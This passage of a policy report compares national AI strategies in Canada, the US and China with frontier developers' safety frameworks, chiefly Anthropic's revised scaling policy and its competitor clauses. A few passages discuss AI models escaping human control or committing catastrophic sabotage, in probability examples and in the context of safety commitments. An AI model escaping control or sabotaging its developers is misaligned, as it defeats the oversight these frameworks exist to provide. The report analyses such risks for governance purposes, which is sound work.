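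The coding records whether a theme is present, not how much weight a government gives it. Egypt's plan for a research platform shared by industry and universities counts as support for research, but a single sentence about research in another strategy would count the same. This limitation matters most for the themes at the top of the table, since a government can mention research or ethics without committing to any action.

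The restriction to English also affects the results. The study reports excluding 11 strategies for their language, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English, including those of six of the eight Spanish-speaking Latin American countries that have one. Of the 74 documents, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, so the counts mostly describe what governments wanted before ChatGPT and its competitors came into wide use. Faveri and Bhasin report that strategies have grown more alike since 2020, but they compared yearly totals, and their sample ranged from three strategies for 2017 to 18 for 2019. Their evidence for this trend is therefore much weaker than their evidence for a large overlap across the whole set.

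National strategies follow regional ones to very different degrees. African governments' strategies are the closest to their regional strategy, the African Union's, and share its emphasis on growth, ethics and data protection. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise may have drawn heavily on it. If so, we can infer little from the similar wording about what each government will fund. EU members largely agree with the European Commission on economic aims and regulation but give less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic strategy and its members' strategies share broad values but only ten approaches, and Faveri and Bhasin regard the regional strategy as more a declaration of values than a plan of action.

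### Ambitions, targets and activities

A country that aims to lead in AI wants to rank first, or at least near the top. Kenya wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Whether a country leads depends partly on what its rivals do, so a government could carry out every planned programme and still fall behind. Dominance also has no agreed measure. Rankings by best model, most computing power and most users could each put a different country first.

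A target has a measure and a date, and the government can miss it. Canada's aim that 60% of its businesses will have adopted AI by 2034 is a target, but not every figure in its strategy is. The Government of Canada promises "up to 90,000" AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, which sets a maximum and no minimum. For jobs created through the adoption of AI, the strategy's list of outcomes gives "up to 250,000" by 2031, while a later chapter projects "over 250,000". The breakdown of the 90,000 is more useful because an outsider could at least count the places. It assigns 45,000 to two student employment programmes, 35,000 to initiatives such as Skills for Success and 10,000 to programmes run by Mitacs, which arranges research internships.

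Many of the goals in national strategies are activities, such as launching a programme or convening a group. Canada includes the launch of an "AI Missions Program", with C$200 million for a first mission in health, in its list of outcomes, although the launch is an output. An outcome would be a result such as shorter waits in emergency rooms, which the government hopes for but has not quantified.

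It can be much easier to check whether an activity took place than whether an aim was met. The US plan, for instance, calls for meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year, and anyone invited could say whether they took place. But the government could hold all the meetings without improving evaluations.

Even researchers find it hard to separate ends from means. Faveri and Bhasin use a coding scheme in which building capacity through research is a goal, supporting research is an approach, and funding research is a principle. Under this scheme, a government meets its goal just by spending more on research, whether or not the research benefits the country.

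### One aim in three countries

Canada, the United States and China all want AI to spread much more widely through their economies, but their strategies differ in how they link this aim to programmes.

Canada goes furthest in linking its aim to programmes, sums and a date. Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The Government of Canada aims to raise this share to 60% by 2034, mainly through two programmes. LIFT, a C$500 million initiative of the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, helps small and medium-sized firms finance AI tools. The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which works through regional development agencies, receives another C$500 million to speed up both the use and the sale of AI. The strategy doesn't say over how many years the government will spend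 either sum.

Meeting the target would require adoption to rise much faster than businesses had planned. Their plans would have brought the rate to 14.5% by mid-2026, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in a year. From there, Canada would need an average rise of almost six points a year until 2034. This isn't impossible, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. However, the strategy has no interim target for checking early on whether adoption is falling behind.

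It is also unclear what will count as adoption. The 12% figure covers firms that use AI to produce goods or services, while the target covers firms that "will have adopted AI tools". The strategy reports that nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI. If such experiments count as adoption, Canada could already be most of the way to 60%, rather than at 12%.

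The programmes only partly address the problem the government identified. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The Government of Canada calls this a "translation problem", meaning that firms are waiting for applications that solve problems they have. Cheaper finance helps firms that already know what they want to buy. A planned online tool to help firms identify uses for AI is aimed more directly at the 78% who see no benefit, but the strategy includes no funding figure for it.

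The US plan has many more parts and fewer figures. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* counts more than 90 federal policy actions. The plan describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck to AI's full benefit, and proposes a "try-first" culture across American industry. The main programme is a set of regulatory sandboxes and AI centres of excellence, where companies and researchers could test AI tools quickly if they agreed to share their data and results. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would make these possible. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead separate efforts in fields such as healthcare and farming to develop standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

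The plan gives no funding amounts or completion dates for these actions. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. That is the closest thing to a deadline, and it would have fallen by July 2026. The amounts are missing partly because Congress controls federal spending, and elsewhere the plan directs agencies to use money they already have.

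The lack of a target for AI adoption is harder to explain, since the Census Bureau already tracks how many firms use AI and the plan directs agencies to use the bureau's data to study the effects on jobs. The government could have set a target, as Canada did. The plan is more precise than Canada's about responsibility. It names a lead agency for many of its actions, while most of Canada's begin "Canada will" without naming a department.

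China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 as an instruction to ministries and provincial governments. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and international cooperation. It aims for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

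The plan sets clear dates but doesn't specify the base for its percentages, which could be people, households, firms or devices sold. The State Council counts AI-powered phones, computers, cars and wearables among the devices, so people routinely replacing old phones might account for much of the rise. Unlike Canada's 12%, the Chinese target also has no starting point in the plan.

The State Council leaves the programmes to other bodies. Four months later, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven others completed a plan for manufacturing. The plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), calls for three to five general-purpose models to be applied deeply in manufacturing by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. A similar plan for the energy sector, translated by CSET, a research centre at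 Georgetown University, also sets a goal for 2027.

These numbers make the aim more concrete, and officials can count agents and datasets more easily than they can measure "deep integration". But most of the numbers are outputs, and the two documents do not show how 1,000 agents would contribute to a penetration rate of 70%. A ministry might also reach 1,000 by counting agents that few factories use.

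Funding is harder to trace because the State Council calls for more government funding, "patient capital" and supportive procurement but gives no amounts. MIIT encourages local governments to give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which help pay for computing power and the use of AI models. Provincial and city budgets would therefore bear part of the cost, but the national plan doesn't show how much.

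| Link in the chain | Canada | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | 60% of businesses have adopted AI, up from 12% | A "try-first" culture in industry | Smart devices and AI agents above 70%, then 90%, penetration |
| Programme | LIFT and the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | Regulatory sandboxes, centres of excellence and work on standards | Plans by ministries and local governments, including "AI + Manufacturing" |
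| Sum in the national strategy | C$500 million for each programme | None | None |
| Date | 2034 | None | 2027 and 2030 |
| Main uncertainty | What counts as adoption | What result would count as success | What the percentages measure |

A government may not spend the sum its strategy names, and it may fund a programme for which the strategy gives no figure. Canada's chain is therefore the most complete on paper, but AI won't necessarily spread fastest there. It does give people a number to use in 2034 when they debate whether the government succeeded, which the US aim of a "try-first" culture does not.

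### How much room severe risks get

The three governments write far more about the benefits of AI than about the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. It is hard to tell how typical this is of the other strategies, because Faveri and Bhasin's coding scheme has themes for safe and responsible AI but none for severe risks from frontier models. They propose adding safety frameworks to the scheme in future work.

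Of the three, the US plan is the most specific about these risks. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, is to evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers. The plan also acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, so it proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability and control. The Institute for Law & AI judges each of the plan's three actions in this area likely to be useful for frontier AI security.

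The US plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of accepting voluntary assurances. Screening would make it harder to turn an AI model's advice into a weapon, because it could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous agent whichever model had advised them. The main weakness is that the requirement does not cover buyers without federal funding, although the plan also proposes that suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

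One of the six pillars of Canada's strategy is protection, but it mostly covers harms such as deepfakes, misuse of personal data and online abuse of children. The government assigns C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, conduct research and evaluate models. By comparison, small and medium-sized firms receive an additional C$700 million for affordable computing power. A separate action commits Canada to "proactively work with" frontier companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. This commitment has no funding amount or date, and is so vague that almost any meeting with those companies or partners would fulfil it.

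The Canadian strategy also reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. It presents this mainly as a sign of low trust, which it describes as one of the main obstacles to adoption. More training may well make people more confident in using AI, but it wouldn't show whether their fear was mistaken.

China's plan deals with risk in general terms. The State Council wants to prevent harm from opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias, and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also wants AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan does not mention AI-assisted weapons or models escaping human control, though its warning and response systems could cover them.

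All three governments promote open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their good reasons include lower costs for small firms and less dependence on a few suppliers. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, even if users remove its refusals. None of the strategies sets a capability level above which a developer should keep the weights closed. The US plan leaves that decision "fundamentally up to the developer".

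The strategies have no equivalent of a capability threshold for other releases either. If CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the US plan would not determine who had to act on the finding or whether the developer could still release the model.

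## What each document commits its author to do

A framework or strategy can describe an aim in detail without committing its author to pursue it. How far the document binds its author depends on individual sentences, which range from promises that an outsider could check to hopes that nobody could show were unmet.

### Five kinds of statement

The developer examples below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), except for the target, which comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of safety goals the company has completed or changed. The government examples come from the Canadian and US strategies.

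| Kind of statement | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Canada will give its AI Safety Institute C$50 million |
| Conditional commitment | If clearly ahead of its competitors, Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The United States will buy a large language model only if its developer keeps it "free from top-down ideological bias" |
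| Target | By 1 January 2027, find ways past its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them | By 2034, 60% of Canadian businesses will have adopted AI |
| Recommendation | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models will not commit catastrophic sabotage | US regulators should set up sandboxes for testing AI tools |
| Statement of intent | "We broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" | Canada will "proactively work with" frontier companies against security threats |

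The word "will" doesn't reliably show how firm a statement is. Anthropic uses it both for its Risk Reports and for roadmap goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and Canada uses it for nearly everything. A more useful test is whether an outsider could tell that the author had failed. Anyone could notice if Anthropic went seven months without publishing a Risk Report, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the company had never broadly expected to lead the industry.

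A target can still put pressure on its author. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for finding ways past its safeguards, with only "moderate confidence" of meeting it. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though it also ran the comparison used to judge whether it had succeeded.

The effect of a conditional commitment depends largely on who judges whether the condition is met. The US government judges whether a developer's model is biased, and the developer may disagree. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and its promise to delay lasts only as long as it believes it does.

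Precise commitments are the easiest to break. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The lapse was harmless, but staff could recognise it only because the policy set a specific deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing.

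### Scoring the wording

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, produced the fullest study of how firmly developers commit themselves. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

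A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that many low scores may reflect choices rather than limits on what is feasible. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

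The 54% does not prove that any one company could keep all those promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies outside that group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A phrase such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" lowers a framework's score. A company that "may consider" pausing development has kept its word whether it pauses or not, so outsiders can't predict its decision or fault it afterwards. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues infer that frameworks are currently better tools for a company's own work on risk than for holding it to account. They accept that flexibility can be sensible while nobody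 knows which safeguards will work.

They also found that the wording had become looser. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the final version that August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had said that its safety cases "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models. In September 2025 it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither company clearly explained its change. xAI's is less serious because it revised a draft, which is open to comment, while Google DeepMind weakened a policy already in force.

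The scores measure the text of a framework rather than the company's conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will score lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A company also earns credit under the criteria for setting a threshold, even one too high to identify a dangerous model.

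Some of the judgements are open to question. Stelling and colleagues report that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's limit of answering no more than one in twenty restricted requests seems to be one. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are best read as a rough measure of how much an outsider could check. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

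### Anthropic's change of policy

In the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this promise in February 2026 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any it already had. For example, security strong enough to keep model weights from state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation.

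The old promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that many readers took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

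The rewrite therefore changed the starting point more than the principle. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters when information is poor, as it usually is, because an uncertain company was supposed to keep its strong safeguards under the old policy but can keep the weaker ones under the new one.

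Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone, since RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

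Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have meant costly safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic replaced the general promise with three narrower ones that depend on competitors:

- If it has a model that can largely automate AI research, or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
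- If there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Part of the condition for the two promises to delay may already be met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that on 9 November the company had judged,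 with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

The rest of the condition is much harder to satisfy. Suppose Anthropic has such a model, two competitors are a few months behind, and nobody outside those companies knows how good their safeguards are. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and cannot show that its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Yet Anthropic cites this kind of close, poorly understood race as its reason for changing the policy. It admits that it often won't know which scenario it is in. It can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its latest model, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

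### Competitor clauses at other companies

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks explicitly or implicitly tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The thirteen are METR's twelve and the Shanghai AI Lab's.

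OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited. Besides the conditions described earlier, the company must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Because Meta's top threshold covers only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall outside it. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with open weights. Amazon uses a similar test, which does not mention competitors' models but might include them.

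Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept its clause on matching other developers' weaker security. The February wording, which Williams and colleagues quote, shows that the company's first competitor clause is older than the September date given by Stelling and colleagues.

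Other industries also measure marginal risk, but rarely against a competitor's worst behaviour. Williams and colleagues write that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. AI companies wrote their own marginal-risk clauses, so they have mostly not had to persuade a regulator.

### Does the argument for conditional promises work?

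Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers, that the least careful developers will set the pace of development if one developer pauses alone, and that a developer that falls behind loses its influence on safety. If all three claims are true, a company that promises to stop regardless of its competitors could make the world more dangerous by keeping that promise.

One company's safeguards can make a difference even though total risk depends on all developers. A terrorist whom one model refuses to help could turn to a less careful competitor's model. But Williams and colleagues point out that the refusal is pointless only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both together.

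The premise helps Anthropic's case even less when the danger comes from the models themselves. If two companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If one company makes its model safe, that chance falls to 1%, even if the other company does nothing. This reduces the risk by almost as much as if the other company's model were already safe. The argument therefore supports looser safeguards against misuse far better than looser safeguards against a company's own models escaping control.

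A company also has to know how dangerous its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company will usually know less about a competitor's model than about its own. None of the frameworks explains how the company would make the comparison.

One objection to the second premise, that the least careful developers would set the pace, is that conditional promises can produce the same result. A single careless competitor could give all the others a reason to lower their standards at once, or standards could fall just as far in a series of small steps. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic can also reply that it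 promises to maintain its present protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. That promise sets a minimum level of protection against these dangers, but not against the dangers of much more capable models.

A pause might also change what competitors and governments do. Williams and Freund argue that it would be a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could prompt collective action. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead published a report conceding that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that its test results might not persuade anyone, but giving up revenue would provide evidence that does not depend on those results.

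Nobody has tested the prediction. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's interruptions to training in August 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show who would take the lead during a long pause or how they would behave.

There is some evidence that a developer can influence its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then take more interest in the practices.

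But this evidence does not show that a company has to be ahead to influence others. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI had the leading model, GPT-4, so Anthropic had its best-known success while it was behind. Amodei concedes that a company can have this effect without leading, though less powerfully, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company that stays ahead to gain influence therefore has to weigh that influence against the time everyone loses for safety work. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe the influence is larger.

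Another objection is that people relied on the old promise. Some may have joined Anthropic, or trusted it more than its competitors, because it had promised to stop if necessary. Such a promise is valuable mainly because it holds when stopping is a burden, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected the greatest burden. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments as a result. They also worry that competitors who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken those frameworks without adding new reports of their own.

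Williams and Freund reply to the objection that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They reacted negatively to the change at first but came to prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

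That is a good argument against keeping an insincere promise. It does not show that Anthropic was right to be unwilling to pause, which depends on the less certain premises about pace and influence. It also does not explain why the company made so few easy promises that did not depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability, and neither would have given a competitor the lead.

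They also argued in March 2026 that a company that sees the problem this way should campaign harder for regulation, because a law could bind all developers at once. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself.

### What holds a government to its strategy

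A company can now face fines in California for breaking its own safety framework. Governments rarely face similar penalties, because a national strategy is usually a statement of policy and not a law. Budgets, orders and elections are the main constraints on a government.

The most concrete commitments are financial. Canada's C$50 million for its AI Safety Institute is a firm promise only once parliament has approved the spending, and a later budget can still reduce it. Congress has the same power over the programmes in the US plan. People can compare a sum named in a strategy with the budget, but the US plan names no sums, so there is no promised amount to check spending against.

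An executive order binds federal agencies more firmly than a strategy does. The White House calls the actions in its plan "recommended policy actions". On the day it published the plan, the president signed an order that made one of them, on ideological bias in the models that agencies buy, binding. But a president can easily revoke an order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

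Deadlines matter only if someone has to answer for missing them. The closest thing to a deadline for the US plan was an official's expectation, which does not appear in the plan. Canada's strategy includes a 2034 target, but the country must hold an election well before then, so the ministers who set the target may no longer be in office to answer for missing it.

Parliamentary committees can question ministers and auditors can trace spending, but both need specific commitments to check. Most actions in the Canadian strategy name no responsible department, so a minister asked about a disappointing result could point to another department. The American plan sets no figure for AI adoption, so an official could cite a different measure of success.

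China's plan binds ministries and provinces because it is an instruction from the State Council, which ranks above them. The State Council itself remains free to change the plan's aims.

### Races between companies and between states

The US plan starts from the claim that the country is in a race for global dominance. The White House and Anthropic both believe that holding back alone is dangerous, because a rival's lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast themselves. The White House uses this reasoning to justify removing rules, while Anthropic uses it to justify making safeguards conditional. Amodei also applies it to states, calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

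The same objections apply to countries. China's leaders can cite American speed as a reason for their own, and nobody has tested what either country would do if the other slowed down. But a government, unlike a company, can impose the same requirement on all developers in its territory. If an American law required a pause, a careful American company would not lose its lead to a careless one, though the race with China might still be a reason against such a law. Amodei accepts much of this, and wants democratic governments to help set the pace of AI while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety and keeps its export controls.

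Anthropic has also said that if it were clearly ahead, it would delay until it could argue that the risk was contained. The US plan contains no similar promise and specifies no lead over China at which the country would slow down.

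## Who coordinates agencies and who decides inside a company

A promise in a strategy or a safety framework has little effect until someone has the job of keeping it. Several government ministries usually share that job and none can give orders to the others, whereas the people who share it in a company all work for the same chief executive.

### Three tests of coordination

An organisation coordinates its work on AI if each action has a named owner, someone can settle disputes between owners, and the owners get the money and staff to carry out what is decided. Suppose an industry minister invites a developer to build a data centre, and the energy minister objects that the grid cannot supply it. Ownership is clear if both ministers know which of them must find the electricity. The dispute can be settled if a prime minister, a cabinet committee or a budget office has the authority to decide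 for them. If the decision is to build, the energy ministry also needs money for a new power line, or the data centre will stand idle.

These tests are demanding. A committee that only exchanged information would fail all three, however often it met, even though exchanging information ranks above working alone on the scale of coordination that Peters reproduces. An outsider can check much of this in published documents by looking for a department's name beside an action, a rule on who decides and a budget line. Informal power is harder to see. For example, a finance ministry can withhold money from a programme it dislikes without formally overruling anyone.

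### Five ways to coordinate a government

Canada's lead ministry for the national strategy is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, and the country has had a minister for AI since May 2025. The ministry knows the technology companies well and runs research programmes, but it doesn't control much of the strategy. The state-owned Business Development Bank runs LIFT, regional development agencies run the other C$500 million programme for AI adoption, and the employment department runs federal student job schemes. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee with its own secretariat, sets the rules for AI inside the public service.

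Canada's arrangement is strongest on funding, since the largest sums for AI adoption go to bodies that already finance firms. It is weaker on responsibility because the strategy does not name a department for most of its actions. The AI minister also has the same rank as the employment minister and can only persuade, so a serious disagreement between them has to go to the cabinet or the prime minister.

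A lead ministry brings its own interests to a strategy. Canada's strategy is led by its industry ministry, which exists to help firms grow. That may be why the strategy treats public fear of AI mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the same ministry. If its researchers found a reason to slow a product down, they would have to convince colleagues whose job is to get more firms to use AI.

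The United States gives the central role to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that prepares the federal budget. OMB issues memoranda that agencies must follow. In April 2025 it told each agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. It also gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI that is the main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks these safeguards unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Each agency therefore has an official responsible for its use of AI. OMB is well placed to settle disputes because it writes the rules and reviews agencies' budget requests, neither of which Canada's industry ministry can do.

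The agencies' AI officers meet in a council that the Biden administration created in 2024. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, compare the council under two presidents. They call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption", in which agencies could use AI if they had inventories, reviews and safeguards. They call Donald Trump's approach "adoption-led governance", in which agencies keep some safeguards but have to remove whatever slows down the use of AI. They also report that 89% of the current council's members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% under Biden. They infer from this that the council has moved from generating ideas to putting systems into operation.

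The memoranda and executive orders support the claim about policy well, but the figures on careers are much weaker evidence. They compare 17 people with nine, so 89% means eight of the nine. Denford and colleagues classified Biden's members by their last job before joining the council, but Trump's by the job they held while on it. Most people who sit on a council of federal officials have a government job, so the difference in method could account for much of the gap.

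Denford and colleagues point out that such councils do not directly implement policy. Members can warn one another about a faulty system or share a good contract, but an AI officer who ignored the council would answer to the head of the agency and to OMB. The council kept its form while its purpose changed with the president. A central office can quickly impose one policy on many agencies, and the next president can use it to impose a different one.

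OMB's guidance also covers much less than a national strategy. It governs how federal agencies buy and use AI, except in national security systems, and doesn't address whether factories adopt it. For wider aims like that, the US AI Action Plan names a lead agency for many actions but gives no funding amounts. Agencies with good technical staff can go ahead anyway. Denford and colleagues expect others to lag, and want the council to share skilled people and working methods with them.

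In its AI Plus plan, China's State Council makes the National Development and Reform Commission the coordinator and tells ministries and provinces to carry out the work. The commission drafts the country's five-year plans and approves major investment projects. It ranks alongside the ministries, but it has a say over investment they want, and the State Council can settle disputes that the commission cannot. Responsibility is less clear lower down. Eight bodies issued the plan for AI in manufacturing, so no single one is clearly accountable if China falls short of 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. Resources are the weakest part of the arrangement, because provinces and cities bear much of the cost, and some are far richer than others.

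Japan coordinates AI policy through a council of all cabinet ministers, called the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it under an AI law that parliament passed in May 2025, and the cabinet approved the first basic plan that December. The council's members have the authority to settle disputes, but a full cabinet has little time for AI, so officials have to resolve most conflicts beforehand. Each ministry still has to obtain its own budget.

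Australia replaced a lead ministry with a dedicated AI office in mid-2026. The industry department had coordinated the government's April response to a Senate inquiry, in consultation with other agencies, and the response acknowledged that AI affects every portfolio (Australian Government, 2026). On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech announcing the office, he described the government's work until then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector".

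The reasons were political as well as administrative, according to *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026). State governments were competing for investment, and technology companies were complaining of incoherence. Some members of the governing Labor Party wanted to attract frontier developers with legal exemptions, while others wanted tight restrictions. Albanese took charge of the subject just before the party's national conference.

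The office's main task is to coordinate the design of national AI standards, which at first dealt mostly with data centres and the use of Australian creative work in training. Albanese also named the ministers responsible for related questions, including the attorney-general for copyright, the treasurer for productivity and the employment minister for AI at work. The office cannot overrule these ministers, but it serves Albanese, who can. He cannot overrule the states, so he had to seek their leaders' agreement to the standards at a meeting in August.

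The office's resources are the least certain part of the arrangement. In the accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton expected the standards to become law early in 2027, but neither announcement gave the office a budget or a number of staff. PM&C did produce work quickly, publishing *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres, in September.

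### Britain's dispute over AI and data

In Britain, the argument is about whether to separate AI policy from digital and data policy and regulation. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (29 July 2026) warned that doing so risks making effective decisions even harder in an already complicated field. Less than two weeks later, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott would lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

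The objection is most convincing where ministers can hardly make one decision without the other. If a developer wants to train a medical model on hospital records, ministers have to decide whether the country needs such a model and on what terms anyone may use the records. A single department could weigh one against the other, while two departments would each decide one question and need a third party to settle any disagreement.

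On the other hand, AI also overlaps with energy, defence and education, so any division of responsibilities will separate some related work. A unit beside the prime minister may also settle disputes better than a technology department would. Whether the split does harm depends largely on that unit's authority. It may do little harm if the taskforce can obtain a decision that binds the data department, but the critics are right if the taskforce can only invite that department to meetings.

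### The Medicare breach

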